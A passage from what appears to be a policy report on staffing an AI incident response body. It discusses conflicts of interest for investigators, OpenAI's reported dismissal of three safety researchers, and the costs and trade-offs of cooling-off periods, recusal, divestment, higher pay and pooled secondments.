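These studies disagree partly because they examined different jobs. An SEC lawyer can impress a law firm by winning against another firm's client, but a patent examiner decides applications from the firm that may hire her. The bank study compared places and periods, so it could have missed favours that individual regulators did for particular banks. None of the three studies tested whether staff were more lenient if they came from industry, were on secondment or owned shares.

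An AI incident investigator's position is closer to the patent examiner's, because only a few developers could hire her and she may investigate any of them. But her reports would be easier to notice than one patent among thousands, and a developer's safety team might want someone with a reputation for finding faults. The body could check whether the prospect of a job affects grading by comparing the grades staff gave to incidents at developers they later joined with the grades colleagues gave to similar incidents.

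### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Investigators also need developers' current employees to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

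Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the researchers said Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure advanced models could still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

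Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an engineer could reveal more than an investigator needs. But even if OpenAI acted properly, engineers elsewhere might now hesitate to talk to an investigator. Someone on secondment to the body would be especially at risk, because her employer could discipline her for what she told it.

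An incident response body should agree in writing with each developer, before any incident, on who may speak to the body and what they may share. Employees would also need a protected way to contact it without their managers' permission, because otherwise developers could use the agreement to control witnesses.

### Remedies and the recruits they would cost

Nobody appears to have measured how many AI specialists each rule would deter, so the last column of this table is a judgement.

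| Remedy | Main benefit | Main gap | Likely cost in recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Makes an immediate job with a developer less attractive | The analyst can still hope for a later job | High if unpaid, moderate if paid |
| Recusal | Keeps people off cases about their former employer | Friends and colleagues still handle the case | Low, but fewer people can work on each case |
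| Divestment | Removes the direct financial interest | Friendships and career hopes remain | High among people who expect the shares to rise |
| Higher pay | Reduces the need to leave | Developers can still offer more | None, and it should attract people |
| Secondments paid from a common pool | Ends the developer's control of current pay | The engineer still expects to go back | Low among engineers, though developers may lend fewer |

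A paid cooling-off period would be affordable. The incident desk and investigation unit costed earlier would employ 40 people for $10 million a year. If eight left each year and the body paid them for six months at the same rate, the payments would total $1 million a year. An unpaid wait would be hardest on junior researchers, who may have few savings and few other employers to choose from. The body could apply the wait only to jobs at developers whose cases the person had handled.

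Recusal works better for investigators than for leaders. An agency's chair influences its budget and priorities as well as individual decisions, and can't easily step aside from everything that affects one company. In September 2026 Matt Clifford took a job at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a British public agency that funds research. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned the following week but agreed to stay until 6 November with safeguards in place, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that nobody had alleged improper conduct.

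Recusal could also leave a small night shift with nobody to handle a case. If the three people on duty had all previously worked at OpenAI, they should still be able to warn a hospital about an OpenAI agent. Other staff could grade the incident in the morning.

Divestment can be very expensive. Anthropic was reportedly worth about $4 billion in mid-2023, so anyone who sold then missed an enormous rise, even allowing for the new shares it has issued since. US law lets federal employees postpone capital gains tax when ethics rules require a sale, if they reinvest in approved funds. An independent body could seek similar treatment for its staff, or let recruits sell gradually while keeping them off every case that could affect the shares. That might rule out every case involving a leading developer, since bad news about one can help or hurt the others.

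Higher pay would help the body hire and keep staff. Raising the pay of all 40 staff by $250,000 each would double the annual budget to $20 million, and still might not match a developer's offer of shares. The body could give the largest increases to the few specialists who would be hardest to replace. UK AISI already adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil service salaries, and at its top research grade the allowance makes up almost half of the £145,000 salary.

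A common pool would suit short secondments, especially when the body needed an expert on one developer's systems. The body should choose the engineer, pay her from the pool and get a written promise that her employer won't punish her for the body's findings. The limits suggested earlier for borrowed engineers would still apply. The source of the pool's money would matter too. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes criticism of White House staff with ties to a nonprofit that a major Anthropic investor funded.

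The body should also stop people from avoiding the rules by changing employers while keeping the same job. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that the institute hired a senior official who led the British government's AI programme, then seconded the official back to the same job. The body could treat such a return as a new appointment and check again who pays the person and which cases they can see.
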